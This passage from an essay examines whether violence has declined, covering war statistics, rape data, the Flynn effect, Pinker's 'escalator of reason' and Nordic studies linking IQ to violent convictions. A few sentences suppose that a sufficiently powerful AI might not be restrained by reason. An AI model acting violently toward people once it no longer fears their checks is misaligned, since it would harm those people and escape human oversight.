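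It is less clear which measure would show whether people have become more peaceful. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Clauset (2019) objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that a war in Yemen should become deadlier when Canada's population doubles. The world's population has grown so much in 200 years that almost any steady level of war looks like a decline by this measure. But larger populations can supply larger armies. If wars have stayed the same size while the number of potential soldiers and victims has multiplied, something may well be restraining them.

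Whether a study finds a decline in war can depend on whether it uses total deaths or deaths relative to world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) examined 570 wars, including civil wars, from 1816 to 2007. It treated each year from 1859 to 1970 as a possible turning point and estimated the probability that large wars made up a smaller share of all wars afterwards. Using total deaths, the average probability of a decline never rose above 37%. Using deaths divided by world population, it passed 66% for every turning point from 1940 onwards, and 1947 was the most likely one.

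### Why decades of peace are weak evidence

Wars differ in size far more than most things people measure. In the Correlates of War, a widely used data set, the median war between states since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*). The Second World War's toll is more than four times the total for the 38 wars between states that the data set lists from 1946 onwards. Clauset (2019) imagines the heights of Americans varying in the same way around their present average. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring people in a random order could meet a long run of tiny ones and wrongly conclude that Americans were shrinking.

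Most war deaths come from a few very large wars, so the question is whether those have become less frequent. Cirillo and Taleb find that, over the past 2,000 years, wars that killed at least 5 million people came about 93 years apart on average. When they wrote in 2015, there had been none for about 60 years. If such wars start at random and the risk never changes, the chance of any given 60 years passing without one is e^(−60/93), or about 52%. A 60-year gap would therefore be unsurprising even if the risk had not fallen.

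If the risk halved, so that these wars came 186 years apart on average, the chance of 60 years without one would rise to 72%, about 1.4 times as high as under the old risk. Someone who initially thought a halved risk and an unchanged one equally likely should, after 60 years without such a war, give the halved risk a probability of 58%. Even if humanity had given up gigantic wars for good, 60 years without one would be only 1.9 times as probable as under the old risk. At the old risk, the chance of having no such war falls below 5% only after about 280 years.

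But if the data can barely distinguish a halved risk from an unchanged one, they can't show that the risk is unchanged either. Cirillo and Taleb dispute Pinker's claim of a long decline, yet they accept that their figures are not evidence for or against a structural change.

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) reached a similar result by simulation. The figures here come from the 2019 paper. Clauset defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which covers the top quarter of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only 5 from 1940 onwards, one every 12.8 years. Clauset then generated artificial histories in which each war began in its real year but had a size drawn at random from all 95. Nothing in these histories ever made war less likely or less severe, yet 62%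 of them contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) reports a reply to this kind of argument from Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat, who say that nobody can conclude that war stayed the same without directly comparing the periods before and after the Second World War. The reply has some force against Clauset's 62%, which counts a lull anywhere in the 181 years. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across the whole record, about 8.5 of them would be expected to start between 1940 and 2003, and the chance of five or fewer would be roughly 10%. That figure supports Pinker more than Clauset's does, but it overstates the evidence for him, because people chose to ask about this period after noticing that it was peaceful, and starting the count in 1940 leaves out the start of the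 Second World War.

Clauset calculates that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he said that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might detect a trend sooner. His test could have missed a modest fall in the risk of war, but he thinks it would have detected a dramatic one.

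Other statisticians find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes, not just the largest, and identified 1950 as the most likely date when wars between states became less deadly. Fagan and colleagues used a method that could find any number of changes at any date. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, whether or not they divided deaths by population. They also found changes around the 1830s and 1994. Since the 1910 and 1950 changes fall on either side of the world wars, the later one may partly mark the end of an exceptionally violent period, which would not show that people had been growing more peaceful for centuries.

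The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was less hopeful. His book *Only the Dead*, summarised in the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), found no long-term decline in how often wars happen or how deadly they are. The one encouraging change he found was that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War. He was most alarmed by how easily small wars can grow. He estimated that a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating for the combatants as the First World War. If there are 50 wars in the next century, he gave a 13% chance that at least one of them will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. At that level of risk, most centuries would escape such a war, and people living in them might easily think the risk had gone away.

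### The latest conflict figures

*UCDP* (2026), an announcement by Uppsala University's conflict data programme, gives the newest totals. In 2025 there were 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state, more than in any year since records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts caused at least 1,000 battle deaths each, the most since 1992.

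About 244,600 people died in organised violence in 2025. At least 94,700 of them died in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and about 76,500 in deliberate attacks on civilians, above all in Sudan. Fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, killed about 14,500. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), working from the same data, ranks 2025 as the third deadliest year since 1989 and counts 188,000 deaths in 2024.

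In a world of 8.2 billion people, 244,600 deaths is about 3 per 100,000, or roughly half the global homicide rate in 2021. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of deaths in the Second World War works out to around 500 per 100,000 a year. So 2025 could set a record for the number of conflicts and still be far safer for the average person than 1942. Neither a few bad years nor a few peaceful decades are enough to establish whether war is increasing or disappearing.

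The increase in conflicts between states is more worrying than the total number of conflicts. Clauset and colleagues found that civil wars tend to become less intense once they are very large, whereas wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. Since 1946, the average war between states has caused about 93,000 battle deaths, compared with about 21,000 for the average civil war.

### What the counts leave out

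Killings are easier to count than most other kinds of violence. In *Enlightenment Wars*, Pinker (2019) says he measured violence by homicides and battle deaths because "dead bodies are hard to fudge". But these measures miss severe violence that people survive. We also can't infer much about violence against women at home from a fall in fights between men outside taverns.

Pinker argues that rape has also declined, citing a large American survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime. The historian Joanna Bourke disputes this in *The Rise and Rise of Sexual Violence*, pointing out that the survey leaves out prisoners, homeless people, soldiers in barracks and students in dormitories. Some of these groups are at especially high risk. Leaving out prisoners could create a false trend because their number grew enormously. Pinker gives imprisonment part of the credit for the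 decline in rape. Bourke replies that sexually violent men are unlikely to stop when they go to prison, where the survey does not count their victims.

Bourke also cites police records, in which reported rapes rose from 1,842 in 1985 to 13,133 in 2007 in Britain, and from 2,823 to 10,128 in France. She expects Pinker to answer that victims have become more willing to go to the police, but says there is little evidence for this because most still don't. The British Crime Survey found that fewer than 20% of rape victims had told the police. But the reporting rate could have risen and still be low. If the actual number of rapes in Britain had stayed the same, a rise from about one victim in 36 reporting the crime in 1985 to one in five in 2007 would explain the whole increase. The law also changed, since until the early 1990s a husband in England could not generally be guilty of raping his wife.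 Police records therefore can't show whether rape became more common, and the American survey leaves out many of the people most at risk.

Pinker responds to the charge of choosing convenient numbers by saying that he used public data sets in full, from their first year to their latest, and worldwide figures wherever they existed. He says that a different definition can move a line up or down but can't turn a steep rise into a steep fall. This is a good reply to the charge of picking favourable years, but it doesn't address unrecorded violence, which is also a problem for colonial killings, or violence to animals, which no homicide series covers. For war, a change of definition may not turn a fall into a rise, but in van Weezel's study it removed the evidence for a fall.

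### A verdict on each kind of violence

Homicide in western Europe has fallen by at least a factor of ten since the late Middle Ages. The old figures are rough, but no plausible error in them could explain the difference. Homicide rose for several decades after 1950, and we can't assume that the rest of the world followed the same long-term trend.

Many societies without states were probably more violent than western Europe is now. Even the !Kung rate, which is low for Pinker's list, is nearly 30 times western Europe's today. Nobody has a representative sample of such societies, so their average level of violence is unknown, and the figure of 524 deaths per 100,000 deserves little confidence.

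The average person has been much safer from war since 1950 than between 1914 and 1945. Reasonable evidence suggests that the typical war now kills a smaller share of the world's population than it once did, and weaker evidence suggests that it kills fewer people. It is still unclear whether a war on the scale of the Second World War is less likely than it was a century ago, or how the rate of sexual violence has changed over the long run.

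The best evidence that violence fell as knowledge grew is therefore the decline in European homicide. But England's homicide rate had already dropped from about 23 to 7 per 100,000 by the sixteenth century, when most people there still couldn't read.

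## Did rising intelligence help to reduce violence?

Most of the fall in European homicide came before IQ testing began in the early twentieth century, so for that period historians can use only literacy and schooling as rough guides to how well people reasoned. Average IQ scores then rose so much that Pinker counts better reasoning among the causes of declining violence. But from the 1950s to the early 1990s, scores and homicide rose together.

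### A century of rising test scores

Publishers of IQ tests set the average score at 100. In the early 1980s the political scientist James Flynn noticed that they had to keep rescaling the tests to hold the average there, because new samples of people did better than old ones. Psychologists call this rise in average scores across generations the Flynn effect.

Two large reviews found that IQ scores rose by about three points a decade over the past century, according to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts. The pace varied considerably. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports averages of 7 or 8 points a decade for some countries, while Shalizi, reviewing one of Flynn's books, mentions a gain of only a few points in half a century.

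Three points a decade is 30 points a century, or two standard deviations. At that rate, someone with an average score today would have outscored about 98% of people a century ago, and the average person of 1900 would score about 70 now. Shalizi notes that American courts can spare a murderer with a score of 70 the death penalty, on the ground that he can't fully understand what he did. Half the adults of 1900 can't have been that impaired, since they ran farms, railways and households. So the tests must partly measure something narrower than the ability to manage everyday life.

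In his 2011 lecture *A History of Violence*, Pinker says that gains in intelligence test scores are largest in abstract reasoning, on questions such as what an egg and a seed have in common. A farmer might reasonably answer that you eat one and sow the other, but someone with ten years of schooling knows that the tester wants a category. Scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual patterns, rose even faster, according to Big Think's *Blogging Better Angels*. Pinker says vocabulary and general knowledge contributed little, although *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* lists vocabulary among the skills that improved. It also reports that rote calculation and visual-spatial skills got worse, which is hard to explain if people became more intelligent all round.

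In *The march of reason*, Flynn (2015) uses the word "intelligence" only to compare people of the same time and place. For changes across generations he prefers "cognitive progress", meaning that people can apply reason to a wider range of problems, including moral ones. Similarly, *Swords into Syllogisms*, a review of Pinker's book in The New Atlantis, points out that he thinks abstract reasoning has improved, not general intelligence. If so, the Flynn effect shows what happened when people with much the same brains learned new habits of thought, which makes it poor evidence about what happens to a mind's goals when its underlying ability grows.

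A more hostile reviewer, in the Claremont Review of Books, thinks the gains are small and occurred mostly in the less intelligent half of the population, but thirty points is not small. The Danish gains were indeed largest among low scorers, which would, if anything, help Pinker's case, since low scorers commit more crime on average.

### Where scores have fallen

The rise in test scores has stopped or reversed in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. It also cites a wider synthesis that found falls in 13 countries across Africa, Europe and the Americas. The Nordic countries have especially good records because their armies test conscripts. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, Finnish scores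 rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell. Norwegian scores rose until the mid-1990s, when arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to drop sharply, and Danish scores were declining by the early 2000s.

Some researchers blamed the Finnish decline on less intelligent people having more children. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this kind of explanation in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using the scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. They found both the rise and the later fall among brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which families have the most children can't explain why later-born brothers score differently. Something in their surroundings must have changed. But *Family-level intelligence and maternal health* reports several American studies in which the Flynn effect appears mainly, though not only, between families.

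Ability in Norway may not have fallen at all. The Nordic review describes a recent study that attributes changes in army scores largely to changes in how the tests work and in the mental skills people specialise in. Scores may also have fallen because young men now use digital tools for arithmetic and because the vocabulary test contains outdated words. A conscript who has never needed long division isn't necessarily worse at reasoning. But if the fall in scores can reflect how well the tests suit the times, so can part of the rise.

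### The escalator of reason

Pinker (2011), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, borrows the phrase "escalator of reason" from the philosopher Peter Singer for the growing use of reason in human affairs. He thinks that literacy, education and open discussion set it going, and that it carries people towards peace in roughly four steps. Imagine a man whose brother has died in a feud with a neighbouring clan:

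1. **Abstraction.** He stops seeing only his own loss and recognises a general pattern, in which each killing provokes another.
2. **Taking another's viewpoint.** He realises that the neighbours tell the same story with the roles reversed.
3. **Giving up special standing.** He looks for a reason why his clan's dead should count for more than theirs, and finds none except that they are his.
4. **Treating violence as a problem.** He stops asking how to win the feud and asks how to end feuds, perhaps by setting up a court that both clans will obey.

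Pinker distinguishes this from empathy, which means imagining someone else's emotions as if they were one's own. The man in the example doesn't have to feel any warmth towards the neighbours. Pinker thinks empathy alone would not have been enough, because people feel it mostly for those who are close or similar to them.

The moral Flynn effect is Pinker's hypothesis that the twentieth century's gains in abstract reasoning also improved moral conduct. Big Think quotes a summary by Singer, which repeats Pinker's words that "an accelerating escalator of reason carried us away from impulses that lead to violence". In Singer's reading, Pinker uses the hypothesis to explain the absence of war between great powers since 1945, the decline in other wars after the Cold War, and the movements for the rights of women, minorities and children. Pinker is fairly cautious about it. Michael Shermer, who believes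 it more firmly, reports in Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* that Pinker wrote only that the idea "is not crazy".

### What reason needs before it leads to peace

Pinker thinks that reason makes people peaceful only under two conditions, which the philosopher Gutting (2011) identifies in Pinker's book. They must care about their own welfare, and they must live among others who can affect it and with whom they can argue. Such people try to persuade others not to hurt them. But any reason they give, such as that being hurt is bad, applies equally to the people they are talking to, because its logic doesn't depend on who is speaking.

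Pinker credits this line of thought to his wife, the philosopher Rebecca Newberger Goldstein. In their 2012 dialogue for TED, he asks her whether reason can force someone to want less cruelty. She replies, "All on its own, the answer is no", and then gives the same two conditions.

Pinker later argued that any real reasoner will meet these conditions. In Persuasion's *Why It Is Rational To Be Good*, an extract from his 2021 book *Rationality*, he writes that reasoners are products of evolution, with fragile bodies and a need for company, unless we are talking about "disembodied rational angels". This describes animals reasonably well, but evolution didn't produce AI systems, and a sufficiently powerful one might have little to fear from the people around it. Pinker's argument gives no reason to expect peace from an AI that doesn't meet his conditions.

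Gutting objects that the argument fails even for some humans. Suppose King Henry believes that people of high rank may harm people of low rank, and accepts that Peasant Peter would be allowed to harm him if they changed places. Henry's view is consistent, so Pinker can't show by logic alone that it is wrong. Pinker also needs the premise that all people are morally equal, and Gutting doubts that reason can establish it.

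Pinker's book suggests an answer, which is that humanist values are the ones any group of thinkers could agree on if they cared about their own interests and negotiated by reasoning. Peter would never agree to Henry's rule. But Henry has to care about this only if he needs Peter's agreement, and he doesn't if he has an army and Peter has a pitchfork. The argument is therefore strongest between people of roughly equal power, and offers little protection to the people who need it most.

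Gutting also objects that equal concern for everyone would forbid a man to save his wife from a fire before a stranger he could reach more easily. This objection weakens Pinker's account of violence less, because a man can put his wife first without thinking himself entitled to harm the stranger.

Reasoned argument has sometimes helped people who couldn't fight back. Goldstein attributes this to people's discomfort with contradictions. Around 1700 the writer Mary Astell asked why, if all men are born free, all women are born slaves. Her question had force because many of her readers already believed in the freedom of men but had not applied that belief to women. Reasoning can also weaken people's sympathy. *Swords into Syllogisms* gives the example of Heinrich Himmler, who reasoned with SS officers to help them overcome their natural pity for the Jews they were murdering.

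### Did the timing fit?

If better reasoning reduced violence, then violence should generally have fallen after reasoning improved. In western Europe, the record looks like this:

| Period | Average test scores | Homicide |
|---|---|---|
| 1300s to 1900 | no tests | fell by a factor of about 12 |
| 1900 to about 1950 | rose | fell to its lowest known level |
| 1950s to early 1990s | rose | rose |
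| Since the mid-1990s | fell in several countries | fell |

Pinker doesn't claim that rising test scores explain the centuries before 1900. He attributes the early decline mainly to stronger states and growing trade.

Pinker's evidence on timing is better for the eighteenth century, when European governments gave up judicial torture and began to execute people for fewer crimes. England had 222 capital offences in that century and four by 1861. He argues in his lecture that rising prosperity is an unlikely cause, because English incomes barely grew before the nineteenth century. But book production had become 25 times as efficient by 1700, and most Englishmen could read by the time of the reforms. Goldstein also traces the American ban on cruel and unusual punishments to the arguments in a pamphlet that the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria published in 1764. This is probably the best historical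 evidence for the escalator of reason, though it concerns how states treated prisoners rather than violence between ordinary people.

Other arguments took far longer to have any effect. Jeremy Bentham argued against the persecution of homosexuals about two centuries before the gay rights movement. If his reasoning was as good in the 1780s as in the 1960s, something else determined when the law changed. The National Interest's *Pinker the Prophet* suggests that chance events mattered. It asks whether open racism might have survived in the United States if Gandhi's campaign had failed and the Second World War had not been fought partly in the name of racial equality. Pinker accepts that chance plays a part, but he thinks the overall direction is real. However, if an argument can take 200 years to have an effect, almost any reform could be attributed to some earlier argument.

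The decades after 1950 are harder to reconcile with the moral Flynn effect, because homicide rose while IQ scores were rising by about three points a decade. Pinker blames the retreat of law enforcement in the 1960s and points out that homicide later fell. He may be right, but that would mean policing had a bigger effect on homicide than a nine-point gain in IQ did.

A rough calculation shows why that isn't surprising. Suppose, generously, that the correlation of −0.2 between IQ and crime is entirely causal, and that gains across generations work like differences between people. A century of the Flynn effect, or a rise of about two standard deviations in scores, would then lower the average person's tendency to crime by 0.4 standard deviations. If that tendency follows a bell curve and the most crime-prone 1% of people commit serious violence, the violent share would fall to about 0.3%. This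 could cut violence by about two-thirds, which would be a great benefit but far less than the decline since the Middle Ages. The nine points gained between 1960 and 1990 would cut it by a little over a quarter, and other changes could easily outweigh that.

The Nordic reversal is a weak test for the same reason. On the assumptions above, a loss of three points would raise violence by only about a tenth, too little to notice in a country with a few dozen murders a year. Men between 15 and 30 commit most violence, and by the late 2000s nearly all Norwegian men in their twenties had taken the conscript test after scores began to fall. Violent crime had been declining across the West since the 1990s, according to Pinker, so falling scores brought no general return of violence.

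War fits the hypothesis no better than homicide does. Intelligence scores were already rising when the two world wars and the worst genocides of the twentieth century took place. Critics often mention Germany, which had some of the most educated people in the world before the Nazis took power. Pinker, in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, replies that people in a society don't all think alike. Germany, he says, had a cosmopolitan culture and a nationalist one that hated it, and nationalists murdered cosmopolitans. When the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told him that neither intelligence nor literacy protects people from dehumanising others, Pinker agreed that neither is a guarantee, but thought they made dehumanisation less likely.

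Pinker's reply about Germany is fair, but he also says that some of the nationalists belonged to the elite. They could presumably reason well enough, but on his account they lacked free debate. He thinks societies move towards humanism when diverse people can argue openly and learn from past failures. Reason therefore seems to reduce violence only where people care about their own welfare, have neighbours who can hit back, and have institutions that let them tell the powerful they are wrong.

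Pinker's examples of "moral stupidity" raise a similar problem. He quotes Theodore Roosevelt and Winston Churchill expressing contempt for native peoples, and argues that ordinary people today would see the flaw in such views. But neither man was unintelligent. The review *Swords into Syllogisms* says Pinker is convincing that the sadistic inquisitors of earlier centuries were nasty, but not that they were stupid. Perhaps people today are less racist because they grew up among less racist people, and only a few of them worked out for themselves why racism is wrong.

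### Other causes of the decline

Pinker also offers several explanations for the decline in violence other than reason. He illustrates them with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that he calls the Pacifist's Dilemma, in which two neighbours each choose whether to attack. The points below for a world without a state are his, and he says they are arbitrary. The other columns follow from his descriptions of what changes when a state fines attackers 15 points, and when each neighbour cares about the other's welfare as much as their own.

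| What happens | Your points with no state | With a fine of 15 | If you add the other's points to yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only you attack | 10 | −5 | −90 |
| Only the other attacks | −100 | −100 | −90 |
| Both attack | −50 | −65 | −100 |

Without a state, you gain by attacking, whatever your neighbour does. If a state fines aggressors, you no longer gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour, but you would still fight back against an aggressive one. If you value your neighbour's welfare as much as your own, you do better by staying peaceful in every case. Both the fine and concern for others can produce the same peace, so you can't tell from a low murder rate which is responsible. The difference matters for predictions about AI, because only someone who cares about the neighbour can be trusted when nobody is there to impose the fine.

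Pinker thinks a state with a monopoly on force may be the most consistent reducer of violence in his book. By his estimate, the first states reduced violent deaths fivefold, and law enforcement in the kingdoms of Europe later reduced homicide another thirtyfold. Rulers didn't need to be kind to do this. Pinker compares them to a farmer who stops his cattle from killing each other because dead cattle are a loss to him. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that people also learned self-control as court manners spread to the lower classes. Erasmus, for example, taught boys not to wave their knives about at the table, out of consideration for the other people there. The spread of manners would explain Eisner's finding that the upper classes gave up violence first, but education might also explain it, since they were the first to be educated.

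Trade gives people a reason not to kill those they buy from and sell to. It expanded in Europe from the late Middle Ages, early enough that it could explain some of the decline in homicide. For modern wars, the political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal found that trade, democracy and membership of international organisations each predict peace when the others are held constant. But Pinker knows of no experiment that tests whether people become less hostile after a profitable exchange.

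**Prisons.** The *Claremont Review of Books* attributes much of America's fall in crime since the 1990s to imprisonment, which can prevent crime by confining offenders, without improving their reasoning. When the review appeared, nearly 1% of American adults were in prison, a rate five to eight times higher than four decades earlier. But violent crime fell throughout the West, so a peculiarly American policy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

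**Fewer young men.** An ageing population can become less violent without anyone behaving differently. Suppose young men commit 20 killings a year per 100,000 young men, and everyone else commits one per 100,000. If young men fall from 14% of the population to 10%, the overall rate drops by about a fifth. A drop of that size matters over a few decades, but it can't explain a tenfold decline. Pinker adds that men become less likely to commit crimes when they marry, and notes that American homicide fell in the 1940s and 1950s, when people married young, and rose when they began to marry later.

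Lead could affect both test scores and violence. It harms children's developing brains, and *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* lists blood-lead levels among the proposed explanations of the Flynn effect. If lead also makes people more impulsive, removing it from petrol would raise scores and reduce violence, even if better reasoning played no part in the decline. Lead from petrol can't explain changes before the age of the car. It also fits the post-war decades poorly, because if it made young men more violent then, it should have lowered their scores too. Scores kept rising, so some other influence on them must have been stronger.

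**Nuclear weapons.** Pinker doubts the common view that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war, because the Second World War had already shown how destructive ordinary weapons were, and because countries without nuclear weapons have also avoided war. Canada and Spain, for example, didn't go to war over their fishing dispute.

Some of these causes depend on reason themselves. People had to think up courts, constitutions and peacekeeping missions, and Pinker counts many such institutions among the products of reason. Intelligence may therefore have reduced violence mostly by helping people restrain one another, rather than by making each of them kinder. Less violence can also lead to more schooling, since schools are easier to build in a peaceful country. Pinker says that a real cause of the decline must come before it and be independent of it, and schooling only partly meets that standard.

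### How to separate reason from its rivals

If fear of the law keeps the peace, violence should return when nobody enforces it. Pinker says this often happens, as during police strikes and in failed states, so few people seem to have become so reasonable that policing no longer matters.

Other changes are hard to explain by fear. European countries stopped carrying out executions well before they abolished the death penalty, although nobody would have punished them for continuing. According to Pinker, parents have become less likely to spank their children in every country with figures, even though small children can't retaliate. This includes the United States, where spanking is legal. Such changes suggest that attitudes really did become gentler, but they don't show that reasoning caused the change. Empathy or a change in fashion could have had the same effect.

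Norway's records could provide a more direct test, because they contain the intelligence test scores of brothers born a few years apart, who grew up with the same parents and under nearly the same police and laws. If researchers linked these scores to criminal convictions, they could check whether the higher-scoring brother was convicted of fewer violent crimes, and whether this difference was larger when the gap in scores was larger. If it wasn't, that would weaken the case for the moral Flynn effect.

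## Are more intelligent people less violent?

Men with high intelligence-test scores are much less likely than low scorers to be convicted of a violent crime. The best evidence comes from the Nordic countries, where researchers can link the armies' test scores to national crime records. These studies leave out women, because the armies didn't require them to take the tests. The studies also measure crime rather than kindness.

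### Convictions among Nordic men

*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) followed 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. The army tested their intelligence at about 18 and graded each man from 1 to 9, with 5 as the average and about 7.5 IQ points between grades. The researchers searched court records up to 2009 for convictions for assault, robbery, homicide, threats, arson and similar crimes, but not sexual offences.

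In the largest group studied, pairs of full brothers, 6.6% of the men had a violent conviction. The convicted men had an average grade of 3.9, against 5.2 for the others, a gap of about ten IQ points. But if you picked one man from each group at random, the convicted man would have the higher score about three times in ten.

Combining the overall conviction rate with the researchers' estimate of how risk changes with ability gives roughly these figures:

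| Army grade | Approximate IQ | Men with a violent conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 20% |
| 3 | 85 | 11% |
| 5 | 100 | 6% |
| 7 | 115 | 2.5% |
| 9 | 130 | 1% |

The true rates at both ends were slightly lower, because the curve behind these figures fits best in the middle.

Joseph Schwartz and colleagues found a similar pattern among 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987 (*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, 2015). In their main result, quoted in James Thompson's *Dull minds and criminal acts* (2015), men in the lowest three of nine ability bands were 3.6 times as likely as men in the top three to have a felony conviction by the age of 21. The researchers found gaps of similar size for every measure of offending. Thompson puts violent crime about ten times as high in the bottom fifth as in the top fifth, but his groups are slightly more extreme. A reader of his post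 points out that Finns take the ability test in boot camp, so the study misses men who were exempt, chose civilian service or dropped out in the first two weeks.

*Initiation into crime* (Galloway and Pudney, 2011) examined when Norwegian police first charged men born between 1977 and 1981. At the age when the risk of a first charge was highest, usually the late teens, it was 6 to 17 times as high in the lowest ability group as in the highest, depending on the type of crime. The difference was especially large for theft and violence, and smallest for alcohol and drug offences.

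Crime falls less with each step up in intelligence near the top of the range, at least when measured in percentage points. In Sweden, conviction rates fell with every step up in ability. The rate was about nine percentage points lower at grade 3 than at grade 1, but only one and a half points lower at grade 9 than at grade 7, because so few men at grade 7 had a conviction. In Finland, the decline seems to level off or even slightly reverse among the highest scorers, according to Stewart-Williams in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*. The very lowest scorers also committed a little less crime than those just above them, perhaps because carers supervise some of them.

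The top grade includes everyone with an IQ above about 126, so these records can't show whether people with an IQ of 160 are less violent than people with an IQ of 130.

### Comparing brothers

Low scorers may grow up in rougher homes, and those homes could cause both the low scores and the violence. Comparing brothers is a way to check this, and Frisell and colleagues did so with 119,195 pairs:

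1. They measured the relation among men in general. On their statistical scale, each extra grade of ability lowered the risk of a violent conviction by 0.19.
2. They took pairs of full brothers who grew up together. Anything the two shared equally, such as their parents' income or their neighbourhood, can't explain why only one of them became violent.
3. They added each pair's average score to the calculation. What remained was the effect of scoring above or below one's own brother.
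4. They compared the results. Between brothers, each extra grade lowered the risk by 0.10, about half as much as among men in general.

For example, suppose one man scores 7.5 IQ points above the average and another scores 7.5 points below it. Their chances of a violent conviction are about 4% and 8% if they are unrelated, and about 4.6% and 6.8% if they are brothers.

Part of the other half is due to test error rather than family background. All tests contain some random error, which has a larger effect when researchers compare brothers. A bad night's sleep might lower a man's score by five points. That hardly matters if he is 30 points ahead of a stranger, but it could hide most of a seven-point lead over his brother. Frisell and colleagues calculated that, even if family background played no part, test error would shrink the figure from 0.19 to between 0.14 and 0.17. The actual figure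 was 0.10, so roughly 60 to 70% of the relation remains after allowing for test error.

The figure was 0.16 for half-brothers who grew up apart and 0.13 for those who grew up together. The relation gets weaker as brothers share more of their upbringing, which suggests that something in the home contributes to it. Frisell and colleagues speculate that this could be parenting, including neglect or abuse. Two earlier sibling studies found no significant relation within families, but they were small. One had only 105 delinquents and the other only 411 twins.

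Comparing brothers can't separate the effect of intelligence from the effects of other traits that differ between them about as much as intelligence does, such as impulsiveness. Whatever made their scores different may also have affected their behaviour. A head injury, for instance, could lower a boy's score and make him more aggressive. So 60 to 70% is better read as an upper limit on how much of the relation intelligence causes than as an estimate of it.

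If only 60 to 70% of the link between intelligence and lower violence is due to intelligence itself, the century of rising IQ scores known as the Flynn effect might have cut violence by about half rather than two-thirds.

### Poverty and self-control

When Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, single motherhood and town size, the relation between ability and violence barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.18. This suggests that the relation does not arise mainly because poverty both lowers children's scores and pushes them into crime.

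Poverty may not directly cause violence. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders* (Sariaslan, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2021) studied 650,680 people born in Finland between 1986 and 1996. Each additional $15,000 of family income at age 15 was associated with a 23% lower risk of arrest for a violent crime. But when a family's income changed between siblings' fifteenth birthdays, the sibling who turned 15 when the family was richer was no less likely to be arrested for a violent crime.

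Ledberg, Rajaleid and Modin (2022) question that conclusion in *Are there really no causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent outcomes?* They stress that the sibling analysis uses only differences in income within families. If a family is poor throughout both children's lives, comparing the children can't show how poverty affected them. This limitation is an advantage in studies of intelligence, because poverty that two brothers shared can't explain why the lower-scoring one was more often violent.

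Poor self-control is a more serious alternative explanation. A restless child who gives up on difficult questions may get a low IQ score and later get into fights, even if he reasons well. *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency* tested part of this idea with 13-year-old boys and found that the relation remained after adjusting for race, social class and how hard the boys appeared to try on the test. A criminal life also can't fully explain the low scores, because *Intelligence and Crime* describes a study in which IQ at age three correlated at −0.25 with later recorded crime.

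But self-control seems to account for much of what IQ predicts. Wertz, Caspi and colleagues (2018), in *Genetics and Crime*, followed 1,857 British twins to the age of 19 and 898 New Zealanders to the age of 38. These groups included women, and the researchers counted any criminal record, not just violence. They had measured the children's ability and self-control at primary-school age or earlier. The table gives the increase in the risk of a criminal record when a child scored one standard deviation worse:

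| | Britain | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability, considered alone | 58% | 27% |
| Low ability, after adjustment | 11% | −1% |
| Low self-control, considered alone | 106% | 54% |
| Low self-control, after adjustment | 80% | 48% |

The adjusted figures control for the other trait, truancy, trouble with schoolwork and a genetic score. Neither adjusted figure for low ability is statistically distinguishable from zero.

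One possible explanation is that self-control matters and IQ only appears to, because children with poor self-control also do badly on tests. Another is that intelligence reduces crime by helping children control themselves and succeed at school, in which case adjusting for self-control and school success removes the effect the researchers are looking for. Frisell and colleagues warn against reading too much into such adjustments. On either explanation, intelligence gives little protection to a child who reasons well but has poor self-control and hates school.

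The genetic score in Wertz and colleagues' study adds up many small genetic differences that predict how long people stay in education. People who scored one standard deviation lower were 33% more likely to have a criminal record in Britain and 21% more likely in New Zealand. Most people with very low scores had no record. The result suggests that some of the same genes affect both schooling and crime, but not necessarily through intelligence, since people with low scores also had slightly worse self-control as children.

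### Do clever offenders escape detection?

Court records include only the offenders whom the police catch. If more intelligent people commit just as much violence but hide it better, the link between intelligence and lower violence could be entirely due to who gets caught.

The gap in Sweden is probably too large to be explained only by more intelligent men avoiding conviction more often. About 20% of men in the lowest grade had a violent conviction, compared with 1% in the highest. If men in both grades were equally likely to be violent, at least 19 out of 20 violent men in the highest grade would have had to avoid conviction until they were between 34 and 48 years old, even if every violent man in the lowest grade was convicted.

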